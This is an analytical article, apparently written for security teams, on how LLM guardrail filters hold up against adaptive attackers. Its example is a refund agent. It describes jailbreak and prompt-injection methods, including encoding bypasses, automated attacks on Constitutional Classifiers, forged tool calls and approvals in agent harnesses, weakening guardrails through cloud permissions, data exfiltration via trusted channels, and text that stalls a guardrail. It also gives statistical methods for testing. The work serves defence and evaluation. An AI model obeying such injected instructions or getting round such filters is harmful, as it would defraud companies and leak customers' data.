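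The general idea does work in practice, though. Ball and colleagues ran 1,097 jailbreaks past an older version of Llama Guard, which missed 34% of them. When they encoded the same prompts, it missed between 66% and 88%, depending on the encoding. These rates only measure getting past the filter, and the model still has to decode the request and comply. Quanta Magazine reports that other researchers used this approach to get forbidden answers out of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. A filter that blocked anything that looked encoded would stop these crude versions, but it would also block some harmless prompts. The hidden requests in the theorem look like ordinary prompts, but the experiments didn't test requests disguised that well.

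The filter also often has less information than the model. The refund agent's model may have the order history and the four previous emails in its context, while Model Armor examines one message at a time. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) points out that an external filter also can't inspect what happens inside the model.

Providers can narrow these gaps by using larger filters, giving them more context or reading the model's internal activity. Anthropic has tried all three.

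### The best case for filters

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are probably the best evidence that a filter can withstand determined attackers. They cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and are designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on most questions about those weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how to train classifiers as guardrails. Developers write a "constitution" that lists permitted subjects, such as school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes thousands of requests and answers of both kinds. The developers translate and reword these examples, add known jailbreak techniques, and train one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. The output classifier updates its score with each fragment of the reply, so it can stop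 an answer partway through. When a new threat appears, the developers edit the constitution and retrain the classifiers.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype guardrail and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and none of their 113 reports showed answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. One report seemed to succeed only because a bug kept releasing text after the classifier had flagged it.

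However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version, which refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model alone and added 23.7% to computing costs. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreaks, compared with 14% without classifiers. But people hadn't attacked this version, so the strong result against human attackers and the low refusal rate come from different systems.

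*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the question. The new classifier therefore reads the question and answer together. To save computation, a lightweight first stage screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger second stage. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activity.

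People attacked each design, this time with eight questions. A serious jailbreak here means one that answered more than five of them in at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| Design | Added computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
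| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost fell sharply, and a refusal rate of one in 2,000 is low enough for most products. The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with roughly a 12% chance of one or none. Still, 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version produced one serious jailbreak and no universal one.

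The probe also bears on the mismatch argument. It needs almost no extra computation because the model has already interpreted the text. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's mistakes overlap less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' mistakes overlap with each other, so the probe and a classifier together catch more. This fits Ball and colleagues' conclusion that safety requires access to the model's internals. A guardrail sold to work with any company's model can't easily use such a probe.

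Outside testers have had more success. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without the probe. The UK government's AI Security Institute later built a fully automated attack that beat Constitutional Classifiers, after more than 3,700 hours of human attempts had produced only one complete success. The attack also beat the input classifier OpenAI used for GPT-5.

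The automated attack only needs to know whether the filter blocked each attempt. Nasr and colleagues had expected their own search to be close to random guessing with so little feedback, so hiding the filter's confidence score gives less protection than their work suggested. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that nobody has yet found a universal jailbreak for the probe-based version, and UK AISI's announcement doesn't list that version among the defeated systems.

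### Why weapons are easier to guard than refunds

These results are a poor guide to how well prompt-injection filters will work, because Constitutional Classifiers have an easier task in several ways.

A classifier can look for detailed instructions for purifying a nerve agent because they are dangerous whoever asks for them. But an injected instruction can be about anything, and may be as routine as a request to copy someone in on a reply, so nobody can write a constitution that lists every sentence an attacker might plant.

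Few ordinary users ask about nerve agents, either, so a strict filter rarely bothers them, but Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry. The refund agent has a similar problem, because nearly all the harmless email it receives asks for money, as a fraudster's email would.

Someone building a weapon also needs many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues assume, from their most successful attacker's results, a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. For a process with ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is

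0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

A fraudster needs only one refund.

Disguising a request can make the model worse at answering it. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. This loss of accuracy is a much bigger problem for an attacker who needs reliable laboratory instructions than for one who needs an agent to make a payment.

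### When is an attack too expensive to be worth it?

Most security measures can fail, but people still use them because breaking them costs too much, and Vassilev takes the same view of guardrails. In NIST's account of the work, the aim is to make finding a new exploit more expensive than attackers can afford. Defenders would search constantly for new attacks, update their filters when they find one, and design systems to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

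For an attacker who wants money, an exploit pays if

k × r × v > F,

where F is the cost of finding it, k the number of companies it works against, r the number of times it works at each before someone stops it, and v the profit each time. Suppose a fraudster would have to spend $50,000 to find a way past the filter, and each company would notice after two refunds of $10,000. (These numbers are invented.) Against one company, the fraudster would make $20,000 and lose $30,000 overall. Against 100 companies with the same filter, the same exploit would bring in $2 million.

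A filter shared by thousands of companies has to withstand an attacker who could profit from all of them, because the attacker can develop one bypass and use it against each company. A fraudster might spend $50,000 on a bypass and then use it to rob a small shop, even if nobody would spend that much to rob the shop alone.

In practice, k will be smaller than the number of customers, because an exploit has to get past each company's model as well as the filter. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, successful attacks worked again far more often on the same model than on other models. Companies also have different settings and refund procedures. Still, many customers probably combine a popular filter with a popular model and keep the default settings.

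A shared filter also has the advantage that one fix can protect everyone. In the example, the provider would have to release the fix before the fraudster reached a third company. That is difficult because the filter classifies a successful attack as harmless and raises no alarm. Someone has to notice the missing money, trace it to an email and tell the provider. Fraudulent refunds will show up in the accounts eventually, but a company may never discover that someone has copied its customer database. Customers who have pinned an older version of the filter may also wait longer for the fix.

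The provider may have its best chance of stopping an attacker while the attack is still being developed. UK AISI notes that its automated attack triggers many flags during development, even though the finished attack is hard to stop in a single exchange. If an attacker practises on a rented copy of a cloud filter, those flags appear on the provider's own systems, whereas an open filter can be run privately, without anyone else seeing them. This favours cloud services, but only if the provider looks for such patterns and acts on them, so customers should ask whether it does.

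The reply also depends on F being high, and there is little sign that it is for injection filters. A typical successful search against Model Armor took about 20 queries, which would cost very little. By contrast, the one serious jailbreak of Anthropic's latest classifiers came out of 1,736 hours of work, which would cost about $174,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. But the person who found it needed only 30 of those hours, or $3,000. Automation will probably lower these costs further. And some attackers, such as a government that wants a company's customer records, don't need to make a profit.

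Companies have more control over v than over F. If the payment code refuses any refund above the order value, the most the fraudster can take from a $149 order is $149. The same $50,000 exploit, used twice at each of 100 companies, would then bring in only $29,800.

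## What can go wrong even when the filter detects well?

The attacks so far all had to get past the filter's judgement. An attacker can also leave that judgement alone and go for the software around it. A guardrail stops an attack only if the request passes through it, the guardrail recognises the attack, and other software then blocks it:

share of attacks stopped = p × d × e,

where p is the share of attacks that pass through the filter, d the detection rate and e the share of detections that lead to a block. Vendors and researchers mostly report d. Suppose d is a perfect 100%, but one attack in 100 goes around the filter and one flag in 100 has no effect. Then 1.99% of attacks reach the model, and if the model obeys 30% of them, the attack success rate is about 0.6%. That is 12 times what the refund company could tolerate for $10,000 refunds.

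Even this is optimistic, because it treats the gaps as random. Someone who knows a way around the filter will use it every time, so for that attacker p is zero.

### Tools that ran without the model

An agent needs software that passes messages to the model, runs the tools the model calls and returns the results. AWS rents out software that does this, called the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore harness. Normally the model receives a customer's message and writes a tool call, such as one to refund $149, and the harness then runs the tool.

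Until the end of July 2026, a caller with a valid login could skip the model. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) explains that if the last message in a request already contained a tool call, the harness could run the named tool directly. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of security flaws.) A guardrail attached to the model call didn't run in that case, because the harness never called the model.

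AWS points out that the flaw exposed only the tools that a company had configured on its harness. That limits the harm if the agent only searches help pages, but the refund agent has a tool that pays out money. A customer who could send requests straight to the harness could call that tool and choose the amount.

This attack would not have worked on every refund agent. A fraudster can't slip in a tool call if the company's software wraps each incoming email as plain text, but could do so through a web chat that forwards whatever structure the customer's browser sends. If the payment code compares the refund with the order value, the $10,000 request fails however it arrives.

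AWS fixed the flaw on its own servers, and customers didn't have to do anything. The harness now rejects any request whose last message contains a tool call from the caller. The fix doesn't cover Strands, the open-source toolkit the harness is built on. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* warns that the Python version still runs a tool call at the end of the message history without first calling the model, and tells developers to keep untrusted input out of that history. According to trackr.live's *CoreBreak*, an analysis of this group of flaws, the behaviour has a legitimate use in resuming interrupted work.

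Customers can also run their own agent code on AWS's AgentCore Runtime. AWS's *Security and access controls* says that AWS provides no server-side protection against such input there. One company may therefore have had the flaw fixed for it, while another with a nearly identical agent has not.

Even the repaired harness checks only the structure of a request, not its content, and it passes some model settings through unchanged. A caller who can change those settings can send the request to another model or provider. If the company attached its guardrail to the original model, the request bypasses the guardrail, however high its detection rate. Callers may also be able to supply their own "skills", which are bundles of instructions and scripts that the harness accepts as trusted without inspection. AWS advises customers to strip such fields from requests by people they don't fully trust.

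### Forged approvals and impostor programs

Google and Vercel fixed related flaws in July 2026. A few weeks later, in August, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, the researchers who found them, presented all the flaws in the group at the Black Hat security conference.

Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents, had a flaw in its human approval step. A company can have the agent wait for a person to confirm a risky action before taking it. NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes how an attacker who could tamper with the session history could forge the confirmation. The kit didn't check whether the tool belonged to the agent, whether the tool needed approval, or whether the approved details matched the original request.

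So a manager might approve a $49 refund while the attacker changed the amount to $10,000. Google rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, the highest score in the group. That rating seems right to me, since a company that distrusts its filter may well rely on human approval as the backup. Version 2.5.0 of the Python kit fixed the flaw, but customers had to install it themselves.

Two packages that connect coding agents to outside tools, both from the web-hosting company Vercel, accepted requests from any program whose command line looked like an approved helper's. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* lists what hostile code could do as a result, including looking up secrets and deploying software. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes the same flaw in the second package.

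The attacker needed more access here, because hostile code already had to be running inside the agent's sandbox, a closed-off area meant to contain it. Both flaws scored only 6.3. NVD reports that the new version of the first package accepts a request only with a short-lived, single-use authorisation that matches the tool and input of a call the model actually made. Such a check would also have stopped the forged calls at AWS and Google.

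According to trackr.live, there is no public evidence that criminals used any of these flaws. But a company might struggle to tell if they had, because a filter that never ran leaves no log entry. The analysis recommends searching an agent's activity records for tools that ran with no model call earlier in the same turn.

That search is easy to get wrong. A simple version compares the first model call in a record with the first tool run, so one ordinary model call at the start of a long conversation hides every forged tool call after it. AWS customers also have to turn on collection of these records once per account. If they haven't, the search finds nothing, just as it would on a clean system.

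### Switching the filter off

A guardrail is a group of settings in a cloud account, and anyone with the right permissions can change them. Eli Shparaga, a researcher at the security firm XM Cyber, described eight ways to abuse permissions around Bedrock in an article for The Hacker News (2026). One permission lets its holder update a guardrail, for example by lowering its thresholds or taking topics off its forbidden list, and another lets its holder delete the guardrail.

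XM Cyber, a commercial partner of the site, contributed the article, which promotes the firm's longer guide, *Building and Scaling Secure Agentic AI Applications in AWS Bedrock*. Still, there's little to dispute, because the permissions work as AWS intended, so AWS has no bug to patch. The attacker first has to take over an account with excessive permissions, such as that of a developer who once needed to adjust the filter and kept the permission. Shparaga gives no figures for how common such accounts are.

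A weakened guardrail is probably more dangerous than a deleted one, because it still runs and may still block the crudest attacks. Harmless email gets through as before, so customers have no reason to complain.

Suppose someone weakens the refund agent's filter so much that it catches nothing, and the company notices after three days. At 200 attacks a month, about 20 arrive in that time, and all of them reach the model instead of the usual two. If the model obeys 30% of them, the company pays six fraudulent refunds, or $60,000. The true figure might be lower, since the model may refuse many of the attacks that the filter used to catch. It could also be much higher if a thief switched off the filter, because they would probably send more attacks of their own.

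The other attacks on XM Cyber's list show that an intruder can remove simple deterministic rules as well as the filter. With the right permissions, an intruder can replace the code that an agent's tools run, or change the workflow steps that enforce business rules. A further permission allows the intruder to delete logs afterwards. If the $149 limit is in code that the stolen account can edit, the intruder can remove both the filter and the limit.

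If someone deletes or weakens a guardrail, the customer has to repair it. In June 2026, the security company Elastic published *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened*, a detection rule that raises an alert when someone deletes or updates a guardrail or changes the settings that an organisation enforces on all its accounts. Elastic compares such a change to disabling a security tool. The rule also flags legitimate updates, so someone has to check each alert against the company's planned changes. Because the alert comes only after a change has succeeded, Elastic also recommends limiting permission to make these changes to a few administrators and using AWS's own policy tools to keep the guardrail's settings in place.

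### Flagged and sent anyway

In late 2025, the security firm Capsule Security tested an agent built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. The agent read submissions from a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing documents and data. The testers put hostile instructions into an ordinary field, such as a comment box. The agent followed them, looked up customer data in the SharePoint lists it could reach and emailed the data to an address the testers controlled.

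Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reports that Microsoft's own safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious during the test but did not stop the data from leaving. longform.social and Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* give the same account. These reports all seem to go back to Capsule's test, so they count as one piece of evidence, from a company with an interest in publicising its discovery. The flaw itself is not in doubt, since MITRE's official record, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), lists it as CVE-2026-21520.

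A flag can fail to stop an action if the filter is set only to report, its verdict arrives too late, or other software ignores the verdict. A test of detection alone would count Capsule's attack as a success for the filter, which recognised the attack, even though the email containing a customer's address was still sent.

Many companies also run data-loss prevention software, which looks for confidential data leaving their systems. It didn't intervene in Capsule's test because the agent sent the message through Microsoft Outlook, which the system treated as an authorised action. Adversa AI notes that in Copilot Studio, this protection depends on policies for each connected service, which are off by default. Customers must also connect an outside security product to get alerts about an agent's unusual behaviour.

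Capsule reported the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it 52 days later, on 15 January 2026. Microsoft applied the patch on its own side, so customers had nothing to install. But the researchers traced the flaw to the familiar problem of mixing instructions and data, which a patch to one product can't fix.

### Leaks through trusted channels

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, is an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In this case the filter did miss the attack, because the hostile email read like instructions for its human recipient. When the recipient later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot found the email and placed confidential data in a web address that loaded without the victim clicking anything.

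EchoLeak shows that protections meant to catch what a filter misses can also fail. Microsoft had other protections behind its filter, including one that removed links to outside sites. Aim bypassed that one too and got data out through a Microsoft address that the browser trusted. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and said it had affected no customers.

In 2026, Microsoft patched another chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the malicious links pointed to genuine Microsoft domains, so email filters and anti-phishing tools were less likely to flag them.

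In all three cases the attackers abused something the company had good reason to trust, either its own email program or its supplier's web addresses. The refund agent poses the same problem because its job is to answer customers by email. A reply that contains another customer's address leaves through the same channel as every other reply. Stopping it requires a control that checks whether the agent may send that customer's data to that recipient.

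### Slowing the filter down

Some guardrails, like GuardReasoner, write an analysis before giving a verdict. The agent has to wait for that verdict, so an attacker who can prolong the analysis can delay the agent. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text that resembled a safety assessment in material the agent would read. The guardrail treated this text as part of its task and analyzed it at great length.

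The researchers developed the text against one small open guardrail and then tried it on others. Across eight models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, it made the analysis roughly 13 to 63 times longer. Earlier methods, which tried to distract the model with things such as puzzles, made it at most 1.2 times longer on the model used for comparison. A common injection filter put the probability that the new text was an attack below 0.1%.

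The delays in complete systems could be severe. In one system of cooperating agents, a single check took more than 12 minutes, 148 times as long as usual, and other agents sharing the guardrail waited about two minutes for their turn. In a test with coding agents, a poisoned file raised the time spent on safety checks for a typical task from about 138 seconds to over 59 minutes. The file stays in the project, so it can also slow the next developer's agent.

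These figures are peaks, or estimates for the worst kind of file. In the case where the check took up to 148 times as long, the average was 8 times as long. When the text arrived in the user's own instruction, the check took only 1.6 times as long on average.

An obvious remedy is a time limit, but then the company has to decide what happens when time runs out. Zhou and colleagues tested both choices on ten online shopping tasks with a limit of 30 seconds:

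| | Tasks completed | Checks that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Attack, action goes ahead at the limit | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Attack, limit blocks the action | 3 of 10 | 34 |

With only ten tasks, the differences in completion could be chance. The time-outs are more informative. When actions went ahead after a time-out, the agent completed one checkout in which 10 of 11 steps had timed out, and it submitted the payment without review. When time-outs blocked actions instead, 34 of 55 actions never happened.

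The researchers say that more capable guardrails do not solve the problem because they follow the planted structure more closely, but their own results are mixed. In a comparison on the shopping site, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 produced 4.5 times as much text as normal, while the older and weaker GPT-4o-mini produced 39 times as much.

It's also doubtful how well the attack would work on the cloud services, which the experiments didn't include. Many of their filters are classifiers that return a score or a category, so they produce no analysis that the attack could prolong. The closest comparison in the paper is ShieldAgent, a guardrail trained to give short answers. The researchers had to force it to continue past its normal stopping point, which an attacker who can only send an email couldn't do. Features that use a language model, such as the translation step in Amazon's Automated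 Reasoning checks, are more plausible targets.

The earlier outage calculation changes if a filter can fail open, as Microsoft's and Google's can, and an attacker finds a way to stall it at will. Every email the attacker sends then gets past the filter, and the attack success rate rises from 0.06% to 30%, the share of those emails that the model obeys.

The provider can limit how much work a single check may do, but the customer still has to choose between failing open and failing closed. The right choice depends on the action. A reply about opening hours can go out unchecked, while a refund can wait for a person to review it.

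### Claims of permission

Researchers found all of these flaws, and none of the cases above involved a confirmed theft. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, examined real attackers' prompt logs and found that the attackers mostly just claimed to have permission. An attacker might tell the refund agent, "your supervisor has already approved this".

A filter can't tell from the text whether the claim of approval is true, as with the request to copy in the accounts department. The company has to look up the approval in its own records and, as Google's flaw showed, make sure nobody can forge the record.

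### Who can repair what

For the refund company, the risks that remain behind even a very good filter look like this:

| Failure | Who can cause it | What it could cost | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool runs without the model or a valid approval | A logged-in caller, someone who can alter the session history, or hostile code in the sandbox, depending on the product | Whatever the tools can do, including refunds | AWS for its managed harness; the customer, by installing updates or checking input, for most other set-ups |
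| Someone weakens or deletes the guardrail | Anyone who holds or steals the right permission | Every attack reaches the model until somebody notices | The customer |
| The filter flags an attack, but the action goes ahead | Anyone who can write text that the agent reads | Customer records, which the company can't get back | Whoever runs the software that should act on the flag |
| Data leaves through a trusted channel | Anyone who can write text that the agent reads | Customer records | The provider for flaws in its own products; the customer for what its agent may send, and to whom |
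| An attacker stalls the guardrail | Anyone who can write text that the agent reads, if the guardrail writes long analyses | Delays and a higher bill, then either unchecked payments or no service | The provider, by limiting the work per check; the customer, by choosing what happens at the limit |
| The agent believes a false claim of permission | Any customer | One refund at a time | The customer, by checking its own records |

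## How should a guardrail be measured against adaptive attackers?

The refund company could read every published test of its guardrail and still not know how likely its own agent is to pay out $10,000. Some tests count attacks that pass the filter rather than payments, and many allow one attempt where a fraudster might make fifty. A security team can get much closer to the answer by testing its own system:

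1. Choose one harm, and the record that would prove it happened.
2. Write down what the attacker knows, what they see after each attempt, and how many queries, hours and dollars they can spend.
3. Build a copy of the system with fake money and fake customers. Fix the model, the system prompt, the tools, the filter's version and its threshold.
4. Attack the copy with the guardrail on and with it off, using saved attacks first, then an automated search, then skilled people.
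5. Count completed harms, and note what the attacker had spent when each one first happened.
6. Send a sample of the company's real, harmless traffic through the filter at the same threshold.
7. Repeat the cheap parts on a schedule and the expensive parts after important changes.

### Choosing the harm and the attacker

People often compare attack success rates that don't measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that reported a success rate of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first method counted as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the second got only one response. With 392 responses, a method that produces a harmful response 1% of the time would score 98%.

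Some prompts used to test guardrails are not harmful, so a model that answers them gets a bad score without having done anything wrong. One collection of 160 supposedly harmful prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and only one of its ten prompts about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

The refund company can avoid this problem by defining harm as an event in its own records, so that nobody has to interpret the agent's reply. For payments, the harm is any refund above the order value that reaches the test payment system. For data theft, the team can plant a fake customer in the database and check whether that customer's details arrive at an address the testers control.

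An evaluation should report a separate attack success rate for each type of harm. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST tested five injected tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* gives an average success rate of 57%, but some tasks succeeded far more often than others, and the damage they would do varied just as widely. The refund company would find an average that combined rude replies with stolen databases no more useful.

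Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect a model's internals, attackers who see its scores, and attackers who see only its output. A company using a cloud filter can't show testers the filter's internals, but it can show them the filter's scores, its settings and the system prompt. The company should first limit testers to what an outside fraudster sees, which is a reply, a refund or silence. If the agent withstands these attacks, the testers should get the scores and a rented copy of the filter to practise on, since a fraudster could rent one too.

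The test budget should be at least what the attacker stands to gain, which was $20,000 in the earlier example, where two refunds were paid before anyone noticed. A test that stops after $500 of computing spends far less than that attacker would have reason to.

### What the guardrail itself adds

Suppose, using invented numbers, that testers try 100 different frauds, with up to 50 emails for each. They succeed in 30 without the guardrail and 24 with it. The guardrail has prevented six frauds in 100, even if it blocked 4,000 of the 5,000 emails. Wang and colleagues found that many blocked attacks would have failed anyway.

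The attackers have to adapt separately to the bare model and to the model with the filter on. If they develop their emails against the bare model and then replay them with the filter on, the filter will look better than it is, because nobody has tried to get around it. Attackers also learn as they go, so the team should assign them to the two versions at random rather than have everyone attack the bare model first.

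A test run with a weak model that follows almost any instruction is also useful, because it shows how much protection would remain if an attacker also got past the model's own refusals, or if the company later switched to a model that is easier to manipulate. A company that wants the guardrail to be its primary control depends on that remaining protection, because it can't count on the model to refuse.

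### Saved attacks, searches and people

Saved attacks make a good regression test, which checks that something that used to work still works. They are easy enough to run every night. A perfect score shows only that the filter still stops those old attacks.

The automated search comes next, preferably with more than one attacking model. When Jain and colleagues pooled the attacks of three leading models, they got up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single attacker found. Weaknesses also differed between defenders. In one scenario, attackers beat Claude Opus 4.6 in 60% of contests but GPT-5.4 in only 7%, although the two had similar results overall. Each scenario had few contests, so the 95% intervals were wide (36% to 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1% to 30% for GPT-5.4). A company that cares about one job therefore needs many more runs of that job.

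Testers should develop attacks on some tasks and measure them on others, so that the success rate is less likely to reflect a quirk of the tasks used for development. CAISI did this with the UK AI Security Institute, using AgentDojo and an agent that ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team wrote new attacks against a random subset of the tasks in one simulated workplace, then tried them on tasks it had held back. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three AgentDojo environments. The refund company can use the same method by developing attacks on one set of orders and testing them on another.

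The same rule applies to the defence. If the company uses 200 attacks to choose the filter's threshold, it needs different attacks to test the filter at that threshold.

Skilled people should test the guardrail last because they cost the most, but they find attacks that automated searches miss, as they did in tests by Nasr and colleagues. The company should tell them how the defence works. If an earlier stage has already shown a success rate above what the company can tolerate, it doesn't need to hire anyone.

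### How risk grows with each attempt

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

One platform that Unit 42 tested missed about 9% of jailbreaks. At that rate, the chance that at least one jailbreak gets past the filter is 61% after 10 attempts and 91% after 25. A jailbreak that gets through can cause harm only if the model complies with it.

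Real attempts aren't independent, and the error can go in either direction. Here are three invented attackers:

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has a 9% chance | 9% | 61% | 91% |
| One fraud in five works 45% of the time, the others never | 9% | 20% | 20% |
| The attacker learns: 1% on the first attempt, one point more on each later one | 1% | 43% | 97% |

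The first two rows look identical in a test with one attempt per fraud. In the second row, attempts at the same fraud tend to succeed or fail together because the filter either has a hole for that type of fraud or doesn't, so retrying soon stops helping. The learning attacker looks the least dangerous of the three at first but becomes the most dangerous with repeated attempts.

CAISI's results show the second effect. When it tried each of its five attacks 25 times, average success rose from 57% to 80%, while the formula would predict nearly 100%. The gap makes sense if the agent resisted at least one of the five tasks nearly every time. The contests run by Jain and colleagues show the effect of learning, with almost no successes in the first round and many more by the fifteenth.

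Repeating the same email may not count as a new attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a paper on repeated jailbreaks, points out that many tries are informative only if they differ, either because the attacker varies the text or because the target responds randomly. If a filter always gives the same text the same verdict, sending it 100 copies of an email tests it only once. To check for this, the paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of tries, where a result near 1 is good.

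For attackers who guess repeatedly without learning, a short test can predict a longer one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each harmful request its own chance of success and use a standard family of curves, the beta distribution, to describe how those chances vary. From this they derive

share still unbeaten after N tries ≈ share unbeaten after n tries × (n / N)^α,

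where the tester estimates α from the first n tries. The larger α is, the faster the remaining requests give way. If 40% of frauds are unbeaten after 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 16% will be unbeaten after 1,000.

This method used 100 tries on each of 159 requests to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries, and its average error was 1.7 percentage points. Applying the simple formula to each request separately was off by 12 points. A request that works once in 500 tries will probably show no success in the first 100, and the simple formula then predicts that it will never succeed. The experiments covered jailbreaks against two models, with attackers who didn't adapt to each response, so the prediction is probably too low for a fraudster who does.

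### What no successes can prove

Suppose the testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. The largest rate that would produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the 95% upper bound. After 100 clean attempts it is 3%.

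The refund company can tolerate a 0.05% success rate for $10,000 refunds. To show that attacks succeed no more often than that, it needs 6,000 attempts without a success. If exactly one succeeds, it needs about 9,500 attempts in total. For the loss of the whole customer database, the tolerable rate is one in 200,000, so it needs 600,000 attempts without a success.

An automated tester can easily send 6,000 emails, but making them independent is much harder, because 6,000 variations on one idea may all fail for the same reason and leave the next idea untested. With adaptive attackers, it is better to count people or separate campaigns. If ten skilled attackers each spend a week on the agent and all fail, the upper bound on the success rate of similar attackers is still 26% (calculated exactly, because 3/n is too rough for such a small number). The test doesn't measure the risk from someone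 who brings a new technique.

### Reporting a curve instead of a percentage

A single success rate hides how much the attacker had to spend. Consider two filters, again invented, with the share of frauds that succeed within a given number of attempts:

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 1% | 10% | 60% |
| Filter B | 4% | 6% | 8% |

If 1,000 people a year each try once, filter A lets 10 frauds through and filter B lets 40 through. If 20 people try 100 times each, filter A lets 12 through and filter B lets one or two through. A company that chose by the single-attempt results would pick filter A, which is worse against persistent attackers.

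Which attack method works better can depend on how many tries the attacker gets. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, one jailbreak method did better than another on the first try but had fallen behind by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, it had succeeded on 75% of requests and the other on 93%.

To draw the curve, the testers record the queries, hours and money spent before each fraud first succeeds. A fraud that hasn't succeeded when the budget runs out should stay in the results, recorded as exceeding the limit (for example, "more than 800 queries").

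UK AISI measures effort in expert time. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail test would rate them all the same. But for biological misuse, the time needed to find one rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* uses such measurements to model how many attackers would give up. The refund company could roughly estimate how many fraudsters a year would spend $100, $1,000 or $20,000, and use the curve to find their chances of success.

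Once an attack works, the testers should replay it, because a thief will. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting an attack as successful only if it works in all k attempts. This is a sensible measure of reliability, but it understates the losses from theft. An email that works in 67% of replays, the rate used earlier, has only a 1.8% chance of working ten times out of ten, yet the thief would still collect most of the refunds, so the company should report the average success rate across replays.

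### When the judge makes mistakes

Records can settle whether money moved, but some harms, such as an offensive reply, exist only as text. Testers usually have another language model judge them. If h is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, m the share of failures that it mistakes for successes, and a the true attack success rate, then the test will report, on average,

measured rate = h × a + m × (1 − a).

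Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attackers beat exactly half the time. The judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%. The second system looks much less safe even though both are equally vulnerable. This could easily happen when comparing a run with a guardrail to one without, because the guardrail changes which responses reach the judge.

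The problem gets worse as successful attacks become rarer. If the true success rate is 0.05% and the judge mislabels 1% of failed attacks as successes, the measured rate will be about 1%, or 20 times too high.

Automated judges make many mistakes when someone is attacking the model. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 responses that an automated judge had labelled harmful and agreed about only 1,437 (22%). (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its description of the scores fits the counts.) On a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Results from attacks that make thousands of tries are especially misleading, because on each try the judge may wrongly label a response harmful.

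The paper corrects a measured rate by multiplying it by the share of the judge's positives that people confirm. This removes false alarms but doesn't restore the successes that the judge missed, and the researchers couldn't count those, because they checked only the positives. A company should have people check some of the negatives as well. With estimates of h and m, it can then rearrange the formula:

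a = (measured rate − m) / (h − m).

When a is very small, even a slight error in m swamps the answer, so people should check every apparent success.

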